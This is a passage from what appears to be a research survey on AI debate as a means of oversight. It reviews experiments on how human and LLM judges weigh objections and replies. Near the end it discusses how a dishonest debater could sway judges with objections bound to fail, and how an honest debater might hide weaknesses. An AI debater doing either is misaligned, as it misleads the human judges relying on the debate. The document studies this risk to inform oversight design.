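No experiment with human judges appears to have compared a helper and an opponent directly. A fair comparison would use the same AI system in both roles, on the same mixture of sound and flawed answers, and would have judges name any flaw before giving a verdict. Researchers could then check the named flaws against the experts' notes in *FindTheFlaws* and use the sound answers to measure how often judges believed a false accusation.

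## Do people weigh attacks and defences as argumentation theory predicts?

A judge who has checked a disputed claim still has to work out how the result affects the debate. Under Dung's theory, Alice's argument becomes fully acceptable again if she refutes Bob's objection to it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people reason this way, mostly with arguments one or two sentences long.

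People withdraw conclusions when they learn more, even conclusions that follow by classical logic. In a 1989 experiment that became known as the suppression task, the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly everyone (96%) concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added a third premise, that if the library stays open, she will study late there, only 38% did. Nobody had said that the library was closed, but the new premise reminded people that it might be. A debater could weaken a sound argument in the same way, by mentioning a condition without claiming that it fails.

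### Confidence after a refuted objection

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested what happens when somebody answers the objection. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and gave each of them six sets of three arguments. One set was about a car:

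- A: Alex's battery is dead, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex got a new battery today, so the battery works.
- C: The garage was closed today, so Alex did not get a new battery.

People rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after reading A alone, again after reading A and B, and again after reading all three arguments. The average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B appeared, then rose to 5.2 when C appeared. C restored 1.2 of the 1.9 lost points, or about 63%. The remaining gap between the first and last ratings was statistically significant, and a second experiment with 47 people also found one.

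Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the test with more people and found a smaller gap. Among the 103 who finished, the average rating was 5.61 for the claim alone and 5.21 after the objection and reply. Another 96 people saw all three arguments at once and gave a single rating. Their average was 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21, so a judge who reads a finished transcript may be affected as much as one who follows the debate turn by turn.

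Rahwan and colleagues suggested that hearing one objection prompts people to think of others. Results from a third group in the replication cast doubt on this. These 110 people first read general rules, for example that nobody can get a new battery when the garage is closed. If thinking of possible objections lowers confidence, reading these rules should have made their initial ratings lower than the first group's. Instead, their ratings were higher at both stages, and the gap between the stages was about as large as in the first group.

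The reply may have failed to settle the matter. Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people to rate the conclusion of B, with and without C. The average rating fell from 5.1 to 4.1 when C was added, and 4 on this scale means "as false as true". So C left people unsure about B's conclusion rather than convinced that it was wrong. Alex might still have bought the battery somewhere else.

A judge in that position has good reason to stay less confident. Suppose a judge gives an objection a 10% chance of being right before anyone raises it. The judge thinks the claim is certainly false if the objection is right and 80% likely to be true if it is wrong, so their confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A complete refutation should raise this to 80%. But if the judge gives the objection a 30% chance of being right after the debate, their confidence should fall to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. We can't tell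 from the ratings how much of the gap was a reasoning error and how much was reasonable doubt about the reply.

### Which way the attack runs

People may also have pictured a different graph from the one the researchers intended. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018), Cramer and Guillaume asked 27 students and 14 experts in argumentation theory about the arguments from the Dubai experiment. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts saw the intended one-way attacks as one-way. Most thought the arguments attacked each other. For example, if the garage was closed, Alex did not get a battery there, and if Alex did get one there, the garage can't have been closed.

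On this reading, B and C are tied, and the grounded extension (the most cautious set of acceptable arguments) excludes A, B and C. A partial recovery may then be closer to the theory's prediction than a full one.

Cramer and Guillaume then chose arguments with a clearer direction of attack and gave them to 130 students in Luxembourg. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in groups of three to five, and answered again. After the discussion, most of the 45 students given a simple chain of three arguments accepted the first argument and rejected the one attacking it, as the theory predicts.

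*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that before discussion the students' verdicts on the defended argument did not differ significantly from an even split between "accept", "reject" and "undecided". The students also drew arrows to show which arguments attacked which. Across all the sets, they found 64% of the intended attacks alone and 80% after talking to one another. Discussion did not make verdicts more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but here it helped the students see where arguments conflicted. Most judges in debate experiments work alone, so they don't have this help.

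### Ties and loops

Theories of argumentation differ on what to do when two replies to an objection contradict each other. In one of Cramer and Guillaume's examples, an encyclopaedia calls amylase an enzyme, and a later article denies this. Two newer studies correct the article, but one says amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other says it is inactive.

The grounded extension leaves the matter undecided, as it did with the two contradictory expert witnesses. "Preferred semantics", a bolder method, accepts the encyclopaedia's claim because the article is defeated whichever study is right.

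On the two arguments where the methods differ, the students almost always gave the bolder answer, which is the one preferred semantics predicts. Their final answers matched preferred semantics 100% of the time in the scientific example and 97.5% of the time in the one about a calculation tool, compared with 0% and 2.5% for grounded semantics. In the Dubai experiments, too, a pair of contradictory replies restored confidence about as well as a single reply. This is encouraging for debate, because a judge who reasons this way doesn't need to settle a dispute that makes no difference to the answer.

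The match was weaker, at 67.5%, in an example based on news reports. One report was that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some students rejected it as implausible, despite instructions to accept an argument unless another argument gave a reason not to.

People judged larger networks of arguments more cautiously. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, told 61 students to imagine an island where some inhabitants lie about buried treasure. Each argument reported what one islander said about the treasure and, often, that another islander was untrustworthy. The 12 networks had three to eight arguments each, and the students saw a diagram of the attacks as well as the text.

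Grounded semantics now predicted 75.0% of the answers, preferred semantics 68.4%, and a third method, CF2, 75.5%. CF2 differs from preferred semantics mainly in how it treats loops. Suppose three islanders each call the next one a liar, in a circle, and all three call a fourth islander a liar. Preferred semantics leaves all four undecided. CF2 allows any one of the three to be trusted, and so rejects the fourth, whom all three accuse.

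The similar scores for grounded semantics and CF2 combine two groups of people who answered differently. Grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so anyone who ticked "undecided" at the first sign of doubt would agree with it most of the time. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly consistent, 22 fitted this pattern. CF2 was the best predictor for the other 27, at about 80%. Judges in most AI debates have to pick a winner, so those who would otherwise answer "undecided" must decide on some other basis, which these experiments don't identify.

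### Readers who see different debates

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) let people decide for themselves which arguments were in conflict, rather than showing them in a diagram, as was done with the islanders. They recruited 69 people online to read one or both of two short dialogues about flu vaccines. After each of five steps, the readers said how much they agreed with each statement and why, and whether each later statement was a reason for or against an earlier one.

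Readers often disagreed with the intended graph and with one another. Some could tell that two statements were related but not how. Readers also saw support where Dung's framework has only attacks. In one dialogue, a speaker says that hospital staff should have flu shots because they are often exposed to the virus. The other replies that a mask is enough, and the first speaker answers that the virus also spreads by touch. In the framework, this answer helps the original argument only by defeating the reply about masks, but a reader might see it as a further reason for the shots.

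Polberg and Hunter also found that people used knowledge they did not always disclose, and that new, correct information did not necessarily change their minds. They call their results indicative because the study was exploratory. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren similarly found that people agreed with the formal theory in most cases, and that the exceptions seemed to come from people's prior knowledge of the subject.

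Judges who hold the same beliefs may still disagree about which point is decisive, because they see different attacks in the same transcript.

Evidence from full-length debates is scarce. Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes (2022), in *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks*, tried to predict a jury's verdicts in 29 university tournament debates, which averaged 4,819 words. Their program first used argumentation semantics to find sets of acceptable arguments, then passed the text of those arguments to a neural network. This worked better than either method alone. Both the structure and the wording of a debate therefore seem to help predict who won, but this doesn't show how the jurors decided.

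### LLM judges and a numerical standard

In September 2025, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, compared language models with a scoring method called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate). QuAD gives each argument an acceptability score from 0 to 1. In its standard form, an argument with starting weight *w*, attackers with scores *a*₁, *a*₂, … and supporters with scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … has two intermediate values:

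attacked value = *w*(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

supported value = 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

An argument with only attackers gets the first value, one with only supporters gets the second, and one with both gets the average. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a starting weight of 0.5. With that weight, the argument about Alex's car scores as follows, if the attacks run one way:

| Arguments in the debate | Score of A |
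|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5 |
| A, attacked by B | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 |
| A, attacked by B, which C attacks | 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 |
| The same, plus an argument that supports A | (0.375 + 0.75) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.56 |

In the third row, C lowers B's score to 0.25 rather than to zero, so A recovers only half of what it lost. QuAD therefore matches the judgments of the people in Dubai more closely than Dung's theory does.

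Sanayei and colleagues used 19 debates from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against proposals, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They removed all information about attacks and support, listed the arguments in their original order, and asked four models from 2024 to rank them by strength. The table shows the average correlation with QuAD's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

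| Debate | Number of arguments | Plain instructions | Three worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The models did worst on the two long acts. Shuffling the arguments, without changing which attacked or supported which, also lowered the correlation for Llama 3 70B with worked examples, from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With plain instructions, the models ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones (0.42 for the shortest quarter, 0.24 for the longest). Worked examples nearly removed this difference.

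Current models would probably do better, but a model can judge well and still have a low correlation with QuAD. QuAD gave every argument a starting score of 0.5, whether it was true or absurd, so a model that marked down false arguments would agree less with QuAD's ranking but get closer to the right verdict. The effect of shuffling the arguments is more worrying, because their order didn't affect QuAD's scores.

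### Whether an answered attack can still pay

If an objection lowers a judge's confidence even after a good reply, a dishonest debater can gain by making objections that are bound to fail. In the Dubai experiment, an unanswered objection lowered confidence in the claim by 1.9 points and an answered one by 0.7. In the larger replication, an answered objection lowered it by 0.4 points. A drop of that size could decide a close debate, especially if the replies also use up the honest debater's turns.

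This is an inference, since the experiments used very short texts and nobody earned a reward for persuading the readers. The readers also rated one conclusion at a time instead of choosing between two answers. None of the experiments tested whether ten refuted objections do more damage than one.

The same effect could tempt honest debaters to hide problems. Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of persuasive software not to have it raise an objection, even one it can answer. An honest debater who followed this advice might win more often, but the judge would learn less about the weaknesses of the correct answer.

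Judges in a real debate also have a reason to punish failed attacks. The objection about Alex's battery wasn't attributed to anyone, so refuting it discredited no one. In a debate, it would come from Bob, and the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues turned strongly against debaters they caught in an obvious lie. That reaction could hurt Bob more than the objection helped him, but only if the judge can tell that the objection was false. The people in Dubai who rated the objection, B, were still unsure about it after reading the reply.
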